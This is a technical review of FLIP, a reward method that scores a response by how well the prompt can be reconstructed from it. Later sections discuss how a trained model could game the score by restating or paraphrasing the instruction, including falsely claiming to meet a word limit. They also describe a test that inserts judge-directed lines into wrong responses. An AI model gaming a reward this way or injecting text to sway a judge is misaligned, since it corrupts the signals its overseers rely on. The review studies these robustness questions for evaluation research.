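*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its hallucination detector with baselines that include this method, on seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, code and agent tasks. The table shows some of the results for answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

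| Method | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MBPP (code) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.525 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words are) | 0.645 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers disagree) | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.697 |
| Question reconstruction | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.692 | 0.707 |

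The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were much the same. Asking for a verdict in words was almost useless, while reconstruction was the best of these methods on average. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern, but here it also holds for the kinds of error that FLIP mostly missed.

The task is easier because AUROC compares answers to different questions, and a model makes more mistakes on obscure or difficult ones. If those questions are also harder to reconstruct, wrong answers will score lower even when the errors don't affect the reconstruction. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem because all four responses answer the same instruction. Semantic entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about a question, did nearly as well as reconstruction, so both methods could be detecting difficult questions.

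The type of error may matter too. A wrong answer to a trivia question often names the wrong person or place, which can point to a different question, as "pandas" does. A wrong detail in a long response is less likely to do this. Deng and colleagues' results therefore suggest that reconstruction can detect some factual or mathematical errors, but they don't show that it can pick the correct response from several answers to one question.

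### How closely a model can recover the wording

A flaw that changes the implied request can be detected only if the change affects word-level F1. When the model's guesses vary a lot in wording, that variation can hide a small difference in meaning.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, studied how accurately a model can recover a prompt from one response. They trained a small "inverse" model to predict text backwards, mostly on text generated by the model whose prompts they wanted to recover. They compared it with RPEGA, which needs no training and repeatedly prompts a language model to improve a set of candidate prompts. The main test used 100 prompts from real conversations. In the table, ROUGE-L measures the words that the original and recovered prompts share in the same order, and cosine similarity compares their meanings.

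| Method | Source of the responses | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inverse model | Qwen3 0.6B | 64.8 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| Trained inverse model | Llama 2 7B | 17 | 33 | 84 |
| RPEGA | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 11.9 | 65.3 |

The prompted method almost never recovered the exact prompt. The trained inverse model often did, but much less often when the responses came from a different model family. Even then, its guesses were almost as close in meaning to the original prompts, so it still recovered roughly what the user wanted. FLIP usually works under similar conditions, because the model that guesses the instruction is rarely the one that wrote the response.

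Suhail and colleagues report an average F1 score of 63.6 and an exact-match rate of 64.8. An exact match should have a perfect F1 score, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. At least one of the measures must therefore work differently from its description, which means their F1 scores aren't comparable with FLIP's. Unlike FLIP, which makes a single guess, RPEGA searches for a prompt that reproduces the response.

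FLIP doesn't need an exact match as long as the good response leads to a closer guess than the others do. But Suhail and colleagues also show how much guesses from one response can vary. They took the response to "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" and drew seven prompts from the inverse model, with settings chosen to produce varied text. One matched the original exactly, and another asked what tactics a company could use to reach out to competitors and find their pricing strategy, which means almost the same thing. A third asked about the strengths and weaknesses of the competitors' pricing strategies.

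Under FLIP's scoring rule, these three guesses would get 1, 0.62 and 0.18. The response is the same each time, so the scores differ only because the guesses do. A response on a different topic would usually still score lower, because most guesses made from it would share few words with the instruction. But if the other response differed only in one detail, which of the two scored higher would often depend on the guesses drawn.

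As mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues reported finding no case of different instructions leading to the same response. If they mean that no two instructions in the dataset have the same response, that is weak evidence, because a dataset records only one instruction for each response, even when others would have suited it. In this example, a model could have written the advice about competitors in answer to at least two of the seven prompts.

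### Response length and similar writers

Wang and colleagues tested whether FLIP works better on longer responses, which give the model more information for guessing the instruction. They sorted responses into short, medium and long, and kept only items whose four responses all fell into the same group. FLIP beat direct scoring in every group, and its lead was largest for long responses.

Because each comparison uses responses of similar length, FLIP can't have won mainly by preferring longer ones. Wang and colleagues also argue that extra length helps a response only if the added text is on topic, since a long digression would suggest a different instruction. But length may not fully explain why FLIP's lead is larger in the long group. The results aren't broken down by subset, so that group could contain more Focus items, which favour FLIP at any length. Long responses may also make direct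 scoring harder, especially for a listwise judge that has to read four at once.

A similar test used only items whose four responses came from models of about the same size. Without this restriction, a scorer could do well by recognising a stronger model's style. FLIP still clearly outperformed direct scoring, whether the responses came from small, medium or large models. Wang and colleagues call this setting particularly challenging and say that a noticeable gap to above-chance performance remains, which seems to mean that some results were still below chance.

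This selection probably makes the test harder for FLIP in particular. Every item in Precise IF, FLIP's weakest subset, meets the requirement because all four responses to an item come from the same model.

### Larger reward models

Among the small models, FLIP's relative gain over direct scoring was much lower at 4 to 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Wang and colleagues also tested six models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows Focus separately from the average of Factuality, Precise IF and Math. For direct scoring, it shows results from each model's best-performing format.

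| Model | Focus: best direct format | Focus: FLIP | Other three: best direct format | Other three: FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 24.6% | 71.3% | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.5% | 67.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.2% | 73.0% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.2% | 76.3% | 32.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1% | 65.2% | 35.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8% | 68.1% | 41.2% | 27.1% |

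FLIP beats direct scoring on Focus with all six models. On the other subsets, the best direct format scores higher with every model, though by only half a point with the smaller OLMo model. Picking the best format after seeing the results favors direct scoring somewhat. But Wang and colleagues count ties and unreadable outputs as zero, which lowers its scores, and Qwen3 14B scored only 4.2% on Math with listwise judging.

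When all four subsets count equally, FLIP still leads with the OLMo and Qwen models but loses with both Gemma models. With Gemma 3 27B, it averages 37.3%, compared with 45.1% for pairwise judging and 45.6% for listwise. The gap is largest on Math, where pairwise judging scores 59.2% and FLIP 25.7%. The averages here are recalculated from the subset scores because the paper's row of averages appears to swap the Qwen and Gemma results.

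FLIP did better on Focus with larger models, averaging 70.3% with these six compared with 59.6% with the 13 small ones. On the other three subsets, it averaged 26.1% with the small models and 26.2% with the larger ones. The two groups contain different model families, but size also made little difference within families. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 28.8% on these subsets and the 32-billion one 27.4%.

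This is the best evidence that FLIP's weakness on these subsets comes from the method itself. If small models were just bad at guessing instructions, larger ones should have done better. But the reconstructed instruction would be the same with or without a calculation error or a false date, so even a larger model can't detect the error from it. Direct scoring overtakes FLIP with stronger models because it lets them use their knowledge. Wang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the better choice may depend on the model, domain and task.

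#### Commercial models

The comparison with commercial models covers only Focus. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, FLIP scored 77.7%, compared with 76% when the same model judged responses directly. The corresponding scores were 75.2% and 73.5% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and 75.0% and 73.4% with GPT-4.1. FLIP's gains were all below two points, and with 495 items, the sampling error of a single score is also about two points.

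Wang and colleagues took the direct scores from the public leaderboard, whose scoring is more lenient than their own. This probably makes FLIP's gains look slightly too small.

Other commercial models do much better as direct judges. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% on Focus, Claude Opus 4 86.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 92.1%, all above any published FLIP result. On Factuality, they scored between 73% and 83%. Nobody seems to have tested FLIP with these models.

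FLIP's results on Focus level off at about 75 to 78% for the strongest models, from Qwen3 32B to Claude Sonnet 4. Higher scores are possible on these items, since the best trained classifier in Malik and colleagues' results scored 98.4%. Word-level F1 could be the limit, because even a better model would phrase its guesses differently from the user. Scoring the strongest models' guesses with a better similarity measure would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues compared similarity measures only on guesses from small models.

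There don't appear to be any published tests of FLIP on models released in 2026. Direct scoring has improved in the meantime. In the tests by Lail and Markham described earlier, the cheapest GPT-5.4 model reached 74.5% on Focus when they averaged eight ratings, about the same as FLIP with GPT-4.1.

### Refusals and one-word answers

FLIP gives high scores to responses that do what the instruction asks, so it fails when the right response is to refuse. Each item in the Safety subset has one response that refuses a harmful request and three that comply. If someone asks how to make a dangerous chemical, a detailed recipe makes the request easy to reconstruct, while "I can't help with that" could be a reply to almost anything. FLIP would therefore tend to pick one of the harmful responses, so Wang and colleagues left this subset out.

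Wang and colleagues suggest reversing the score for such requests, so that a response gets a lower reward the more closely the guess matches the instruction. This would penalise the recipe, but a program would first have to decide which requests to refuse, which is a large part of the task. The reversed score would also favour irrelevant text, since a paragraph about gardening reveals less about the request than a refusal does. A helpful refusal often names the request and explains what is wrong with it, so it would score worse than a vague one. They haven't tested the idea. They also suggest leaving refusals to LLM judges, which seems more practical when a strong judge is available.

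A one-word answer contains too little information to reconstruct its instruction. One question in the Ties subset is "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model given only "green" cannot infer that question. The subset also tests whether a scorer treats equally good answers alike. A scorer does well if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and if the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. FLIP would probably infer different questions from "red" and "green" and give the two answers different scores, even though they are equally correct.

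Wang and colleagues reply that simpler methods such as exact matching can handle very short answers, and that reward models are most useful for longer ones. But exact matching requires a list of correct answers, and FLIP is attractive partly because it doesn't need one. Without such a list, a direct judge can at least use the fact that green is a colour of the rainbow.

Word-level F1 also fails when the guess and the instruction are in different languages, though it sometimes ranks the responses correctly by accident. If a user writes in Spanish and only one of four candidates replies in English, that reply will probably score very low, and the user may well have preferred one in Spanish. If all four reply in English, they may all score close to zero even if some are much better than others. Wang and colleagues consider such cases rare, but a multilingual application would have to deal with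 them, for example by translating the guesses.

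## Choosing among candidates and training with the score

Much of FLIP's lead on RewardBench 2 depends on counting ties and unreadable outputs as errors. Wang and colleagues also ran two kinds of test that don't need such a rule, because they measure the quality of the responses a scorer helps produce. In one, the scorer picks the best of several responses, and in the other it supplies the reward for training a model.

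### Picking the best of 16 responses

For the first test, Tulu-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 responses per prompt for 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval contains requests with rules that a program can check. AlpacaEval and Human Interest contain open-ended questions, so Wang and colleagues report a reward score for them instead of accuracy. For IFEval, they used an earlier version of Tulu with only supervised training, because the finished model scored too well for the experiment.

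The five scorers were OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The table shows the average quality of the responses FLIP chose. The last column is a control that skips the guessing step.

| Benchmark | One response | FLIP, best of 4 | FLIP, best of 16 | Word overlap only, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (accuracy) | 23.67% | 24.20% | 27.13% | 22.33% |
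| IFEval (accuracy) | 54.00% | 59.70% | 62.50% | 52.33% |
| AlpacaEval (reward) | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| Human Interest (reward) | 29.99 | 31.05 | 31.51 | 24.71 |

FLIP improved the results on all four benchmarks. The IFEval gain of 8.5 points means about 25 more of the 300 responses followed every rule, which is hard to attribute to chance. The MATH gain of 3.5 points is only about ten problems. Accuracy on 300 problems has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so chance could account for much of that gain.

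The rules may explain why FLIP did better on IFEval than on Precise IF, the RewardBench 2 subset where it did no better than chance. Many of IFEval's rules, such as answering in JSON or using a set number of bullet points, are visible in a response that follows them, so a model has a fair chance of including them when it guesses the instruction. Ordinary samples from one model also vary in other ways, and FLIP can gain by avoiding responses that stray from the request.

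Wang and colleagues plotted their comparison of FLIP with direct judges but did not list the numbers. They report that FLIP substantially outperformed all three direct formats on every benchmark and that its results fluctuated less as the number of candidates grew. Pointwise rating came second. Listwise and pairwise judging did worse, and in some cases the chosen responses got worse as more candidates were added.

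Pointwise rating had the lowest average of the four methods on RewardBench 2 but came second here. Ties do less harm in best-of-N sampling, so this result supports the earlier suspicion that they lowered its RewardBench 2 average. Unreadable outputs still affect the results, so the test shows which method gives a user better responses but doesn't separate poor judgment from poor formatting.

It also doesn't show that FLIP is the best way to use 16 responses, because the published comparison covers only direct judges and the word-overlap control. It leaves out other methods, such as a majority vote over the final answers on MATH.

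### Word overlap without a guess

FLIP measures the word-level F1 between the real instruction and a guess. The control measures it between the instruction and the response itself:

r(x, y) = F1(x, y)

This simpler score generally does worse than FLIP, which suggests that FLIP doesn't work only because good responses reuse the instruction's vocabulary. With 16 candidates, the simpler score chose worse responses than a single sample on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, where it was still well behind FLIP. Wang and colleagues' claim that it consistently underperforms FLIP is slightly too strong, because it did better on AlpacaEval with two and five candidates and on IFEval with two. From seven candidates upwards, FLIP was ahead on all four benchmarks.

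The control is weak, though, because it heavily favours short responses. Suppose an instruction has ten words after the clean-up. A 50-word response that uses six of them scores 12/60, or 0.20, while a 300-word response that uses all ten scores 20/310, or 0.06. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to be unusually short. This could explain why the control's reward on Human Interest fell with every extra candidate.

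The result rules out raw overlap, as measured by F1, as the source of FLIP's gains, but it doesn't show that the model has to infer an instruction. A guessed instruction is also a short summary of the response, closer in length to the actual instruction. A better control would be to compare the instruction with a one-sentence summary of the response written by the same model. If the summaries worked as well as the guesses, the benefit would come from condensing the response.

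### Training a model on the score

For the training test, Wang and colleagues started with OLMo3-7B-Think-DPO, an intermediate version of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It has had supervised and preference training but not the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full recipe.

Wang and colleagues replaced that last stage with GRPO on 12,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A Qwen3 model with either 1.7 or 4 billion parameters scored the responses, using either FLIP or direct ratings. The table compares the four trained models with the starting model and the developers' final version. BBH tests reasoning, GPQA tests graduate-level science, IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, and Minerva Math tests mathematics.

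| Model | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| Direct ratings, 1.7B scorer | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
| FLIP, 1.7B scorer | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| Direct ratings, 4B scorer | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| FLIP, 4B scorer | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |
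| Developers' final version | 86.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 19.8 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

All four runs raised the average. FLIP beat direct ratings on every benchmark with both scorers, by an average of 1.1 points with the smaller scorer and 0.8 with the larger one. More than half of the lead with the smaller scorer came from IFEval.

GPQA is an exception to the general improvement. With the 1.7-billion-parameter scorer, the GPQA score fell from 44.9 to 43.1 under FLIP and 42.9 under direct ratings, although Wang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across general knowledge and the other areas. The fall may have little to do with the scorer, since the developers' final version also scored below the starting model, and *Olmo 3* reports a similar fall in the developers' own tests, from 48.6 to 46.2.

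Direct ratings did better here than their RewardBench 2 results suggest. Even the small judge, whose pointwise accuracy on that benchmark was 24.0%, produced about half as much improvement as FLIP. Ties may again be part of the reason, because a prompt whose responses all get the same rating contributes nothing but does no harm.

FLIP's scores rarely tie, which both helps and hurts training. Standard GRPO rescales each group's scores, so four responses at 0.40 and four at 0.42 get the same advantages as they would at 0.2 and 0.8. Chance differences in how FLIP phrases its guesses can therefore produce training signals as large as those from wide score gaps. These errors should largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, whereas a prompt whose responses all tie contributes nothing. FLIP's lead could therefore come partly from producing a usable signal more often. A judge that averaged several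 ratings, or calculated its rating from the probabilities it assigns to each possible rating, might close some of the gap.

### What a one-point lead can support

The results table gives one figure per benchmark, with no error bars and no sign of repeated training runs. The figures would change slightly if the same models were evaluated again, and retraining would produce different models.

Evaluation noise can be large on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points from rerunning nine models 20 times on three sets of mathematics problems, the smallest with 30 problems. The noise is much lower on the benchmarks used here. In *Olmo 3*, the average standard deviation between runs is 1.48 points for GPQA, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.39 for BBH. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026)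 reports about 2.0 for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and between 0.65 and 0.99 for IFBench.

The difference between two scores varies about 1.4 times as much as either score does. By this measure, most of the GPQA changes in the table could be noise, including both the fall with the smaller scorer and FLIP's 1.8-point lead with the larger one. FLIP's 3.3-point lead on IFEval with the smaller scorer is probably too big to be evaluation noise alone, but with the larger scorer the lead is only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues see FLIP's higher IFEval score with the smaller scorer as evidence that the method particularly suits small models, but it could equally mean that one training run turned out well.

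Two studies that repeated GRPO training give a rough idea of how much runs differ. In *QLPO* (2026), which reports three runs per model, the average over five benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for a 3-billion-parameter one. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.45 for both models. If Wang and colleagues' runs vary by similar amounts, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points. FLIP's leads of 1.1 and 0.8 are then roughly one to two standard deviations. Both leads point in the same direction, which makes luck less likely, but they are still weak evidence that FLIP is a better training signal than direct ratings. The ten benchmark wins are not independent evidence, because each set of five measures the same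 pair of trained models.

A standard formula gives the number of training runs needed per method to detect a true difference Δ when single runs have a standard deviation of σ:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

This allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a one-point difference, it gives four runs if σ is 0.5 and eight if σ is 0.7. Noisier training needs far more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports a standard deviation of about five points. At that level, detecting even a two-point gain takes about 99 runs per method. Three runs can be persuasive when the gain is larger than the noise. The method in *The Illusion of Diversity* beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six paired comparisons, three at each of two model sizes.

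The improvement over the starting model is more certain, at 2.3 and 2.6 points for FLIP, but it's less clear how much of it comes from accurate scores. Minerva Math rose by about three points in all four runs, although the training prompts were general chat and small scorers are poor at spotting mathematical errors. Training may have improved something more basic, such as finishing an answer within the length limit. A run with random rewards, or with the word-overlap score, would show how much of the gain depends on a good scorer.

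Wang and colleagues also point out that FLIP beats the developers' final version on some benchmarks, including IFBench. But the final stage of training raised the IFBench score only from 18.8 to 19.8 in their tests, compared with 28.3 to 41.6 in the developers' own. Evaluation settings greatly affect the score, so a lead of less than a point over the final version means little.

### Restating the instruction

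Unlike best-of-N sampling, training lets the model learn whatever raises the score. Developers often use a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, but Wang and colleagues set this penalty to zero. If FLIP has an exploitable weakness, this set-up gives the model some room to learn to exploit it.

An obvious way for a model to raise its score is to restate the instruction in its response. In the earlier example, the instruction was "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words". If a good response says nothing about its length, the model reconstructing the instruction might guess "Explain photosynthesis briefly", which scores 0.44. If the response opens with "Here is an explanation of photosynthesis in under 100 words", that model could recover the instruction exactly, and the score would be 1. A 130-word response with the same opening would also score 1, so the model being trained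 could get a high reward for falsely claiming to meet the word limit.

To see whether this happened, Wang and colleagues checked IFBench responses from before training and from step 400 of a FLIP run.

| What the response contains | Before training | After training with FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| A paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

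Copying the prompt became less common, and paraphrasing it hardly changed. Wang and colleagues say this is because a restated prompt is just more text for the scorer to summarise, and the scorer's guess at the prompt still depends on the rest of the response. They add that restating the prompt often makes a response worse.

The starting model already copied some or all of the prompt in about a third of these responses. Training therefore had plenty of copying to reinforce, and the decline suggests that copying didn't score well. Wang and colleagues say that responses repeating the instruction are relatively rare, which fits poorly with these figures, but they also say that the rate varies between models.

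But the evidence comes from one run, and at 24 prompts per step, the model had processed only 9,600 prompts by step 400, less than one pass through the training set. A longer run would give it more time to find a way of restating the request that raises its score. The check also used benchmark prompts instead of the chat prompts that the model trained on, and there are no matching figures for the runs with direct ratings. If copying fell just as much in those runs, the decline would reflect reinforcement learning in general, not FLIP's resistance to copying. Paraphrases deserve the most attention in a longer test, because they can reveal the instruction and still pass a simple filter for exact copies.

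### Text inserted to sway the scorer

Someone who wants a response to win can also add text aimed at the scorer. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2 by randomly picking one wrong response to each prompt and inserting a line into it. For direct judges, the line was an instruction to favour that response. For FLIP, it was a paraphrase of the real instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the paraphrase.

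FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size, but it also started with the highest accuracy, so this result alone doesn't show that it was harder to fool. The results also combine all the subsets, although FLIP had a large advantage only on Focus. Adding a paraphrase of the real request to an off-topic response targets the signal that FLIP relies on in that subset.

The two attacks are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues note that developers may have trained general-purpose models to resist commands aimed at judges, but nobody has trained them to resist attacks on FLIP. They acknowledge that such attacks remain possible and leave effective defences to future work. Simple rules could detect a word-for-word copy of the instruction, but a paraphrase would be harder to catch, especially since many honest responses begin by saying what they will do. The test also used fixed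 lines of text, and an attacker who could query the scorer repeatedly and keep the most effective wording would probably do more damage.

### Longer responses

FLIP might also reward padding, because a longer response gives the scorer more clues about the instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that off-topic padding doesn't help, and they report that response length did not grow in step with the gains during GRPO training. They add that the benchmarks have checkable answers, so a longer response isn't automatically more accurate.

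The last point shows that the trained models improved, but a response can be both correct and padded. It also applies less well to a reasoning model, which may get more answers right by working for longer. The point about length is more relevant, but Wang and colleagues don't report the lengths, and one run would be a weak test anyway. In the repeated GRPO runs in *QLPO*, average response length had a standard deviation of about 12% between runs for both models, so a moderate increase caused by FLIP could easily go unnoticed.

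Programs can check the results on MATH and IFEval, so the best-of-N gains there can't come from a grader's bias toward long responses. That bias is harder to rule out on AlpacaEval and Human Interest, where a model supplies the reward. If that model also scores longer responses higher, a length bias in FLIP would look like an improvement in quality. Reporting the average length of the chosen responses next to their rewards would be a simple way to check.

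## Whether a gap between generating and judging explains the results

Wang and colleagues think FLIP works because language models are better at producing text than at judging it. They call this difference the validation-generation gap and present it as a hypothesis. Their argument has three premises:

- A model can often generate a good output yet fail to judge such an output correctly.
- This gap is wider in small models.
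- Reconstructing an instruction is a kind of generating, while rating a response is a kind of judging.

If all three premises hold, reconstruction should beat direct scoring, and the margin should be largest in the smallest models. The RewardBench 2 results broadly fit that prediction, but other explanations fit them too, and the evidence for the premises is mixed.

### Do models generate better than they judge?

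Wang and colleagues rely on two papers from 2023. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, summarising and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. Both models did so on seven.

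The paradox compares models with people, rather than a model's ability to generate with its own ability to judge. Suppose a model writes correct answers 90% of the time and picks them 92% of the time, while people score 88% and 97%. The model fits the paradox because it beats people at writing answers but trails them at picking them, even though it judges slightly better than it generates. In the paper's image tests, models scored lower at generating than at picking, although different models did the two tasks.

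Picking the right option also gets much harder as the wrong options become more plausible. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were about something else, but 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. Because a model's judging ability varies with the options, there is no single level of it to compare with the model's generating ability.

The other paper, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), measured how often a model agrees with itself when it answers a question and then judges its own answer. A model could pass this test by always approving, so the researchers sometimes asked for a wrong answer or shuffled the options, which puts chance at about 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, which Wang and colleagues cite as 76%. It reached about 95% on trivia and on rewriting text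 in a given style. Its average was lower mainly because of an arithmetic puzzle (62.0%) and a task about staying in character (52.0%).

An inconsistency between what a model generates and how it judges doesn't show whether the generating or the judging was wrong. Li and colleagues also scored the two separately for Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Task | Generating | Judging |
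|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Staying in character | 41.8% | 81.7% |
| Trivia | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Style | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| Harmful questions | 75.4% | 85.7% |

Judging scores higher than generating on four of the six tasks. But the judge has only two options, so it would get 50% by guessing, while a guess at a sum is almost never right. When the judging scores are rescaled so that 50% becomes zero, judging is ahead on only two tasks. The data can therefore support either conclusion about which ability is stronger, depending on how the two are compared.

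Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, provide better evidence for the gap because they compared solving and judging question by question. They asked each model to pick the better of two responses to questions it could solve. The models picked wrongly on 14 to 37% of these questions, where guessing would be wrong on 50%. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all the models. So the models could usually compare responses correctly when given the answer, but they often failed to work it out while judging. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each question before judging it, with rewards for both, raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.0% to 72.7%.

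These models had abilities they didn't use as judges. But the 14 to 37% figure covers only questions the models could solve. A model can also judge an answer correctly when it can't solve the question itself, so the figure doesn't show whether the models were better at generating or judging overall.

#### Evidence that judging comes first

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the opposite pattern for simple facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could already know them. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the answer, confirm it, and reject a wrong one.

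All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. For a time, recognition was well above chance while generation was near zero, so lucky guesses don't explain the difference. The models included 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, families and sizes that Wang and colleagues also tested. Further training on unrelated facts made generation collapse, while recognition faded more slowly.

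The same pattern appears in deployed models. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong score, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Choosing at random in the remaining cases would make it right 84% of the time.

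Judging did fail in one of Davidson and colleagues' experiments. When they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A model that accepts both answers can't rank them, even though it would generate the right one.

The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks differ. Recognising a fact takes one step, whereas judging a mathematical solution can require solving the problem. Models tend to be poor judges when judging requires work that they fail to do, but they don't seem to be better at generating than at judging in general.

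### Is the gap wider in small models?

Wang and colleagues say smaller models are less consistent between generating and judging. In Li and colleagues' main results, Alpaca-30B was consistent 59.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% to 79.1% for three OpenAI models. But these models differ in much more than size, and GPT-3.5 was more consistent than GPT-4.

A fairer comparison is between Alpaca-30B and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, which Li and colleagues tested on two tasks. The smaller model was less consistent on style, at 60.7% against about 75%, but more consistent on harmful questions, at 58.1% against 51.6%. On style, the larger model scored 13.8 points higher at generating than at judging, while the smaller one scored 1.9 points lower at generating. There is no sign here that the smaller model had a wider gap in favour of generation, though two tasks are very little evidence.

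Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, provide stronger support for the idea that small models judge badly. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and grade them, then kept the answers with good grades. They call the resulting rise in accuracy the generation-verification gap. Despite the similar name, a large gap here is a good sign about the model's judging, because it means that the grades helped.

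On mathematics, filtering did not help models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under nearly any grading method. These models could solve some of the problems, but their grades didn't separate correct solutions from wrong ones. With some methods, including written scores from 1 to 10, models trained with more computation achieved a steadily larger share of the possible improvement.

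This shows that small models are worse at judging, but they are also worse at generating. Wang and colleagues' premise requires judging to decline faster than generating, and the size of the gain from filtering doesn't measure whether it does. A positive gain also doesn't prove that a model judges better than it generates, because even weakly informative grades can raise accuracy.

Some judging problems also persist in large models. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers to factual questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one point for Qwen2 models, even the one with 72 billion parameters. A model that has learned something false will tend to both state it and approve it. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' results because they mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, which is closer to a reward model's task of scoring another model's responses.

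For facts, small models may even be better at judging than at generating. Davidson and colleagues compared large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 and found that recognition outperformed generation by a wider margin in the smaller ones. Part of that difference arose because the smallest GPT-5.4 model refused most questions about less widely covered facts. The smaller models also lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. A judge that approves too readily would give many responses similar high ratings, which could explain poor direct scoring even if the model were no better at generating than at judging.

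Comparisons across models can't settle the question. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and by their accuracy as judges, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for both. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on another, after the researchers dropped more than half the comparisons because GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Models that write better responses are therefore usually better judges. But if every model's judging score fell by 20 points, the rankings and the correlation would stay the same, so a high correlation is compatible with a gap of any size.

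### Is reconstruction a form of generating?

In these studies, generating usually means answering a question and judging means checking an answer. FLIP instead has the model generate the question. A model could be good at answering questions and bad at guessing what someone asked, or the reverse. No study seems to compare these abilities in the same small models.

West and colleagues came closest with a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a given summary, or the conversation leading up to a given line of dialogue. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about their own text and often got them wrong, even though the researchers used only texts that people had checked. This shows that the models could write a suitable context and still misread it. But they were among the strongest models of their time, and the test doesn't show whether a model with one billion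 parameters can infer a request from a response.

FLIP's results fit the proposed explanation poorly in one respect. Sun and colleagues found that judges failed on mathematics and knowledge questions because they didn't work out the answer. Reconstructing the question doesn't require working out the answer either, so FLIP can't make up for that failure, and its results on Factuality and Math are close to chance.

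If a gap between generating and judging explains FLIP's success, it is probably a narrower one. A small model may be able to say what a response is about but fail to notice that the user asked for something else. The earlier comparison of similarity measures is some evidence for this. The Qwen3 models did much worse when they rated how similar their own guesses were to the real instruction than when a program counted shared words, so the guesses contained information that was missing from the ratings. But a 32-billion-parameter judge also did worse than the word count, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

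### Do finer scores explain the lead?

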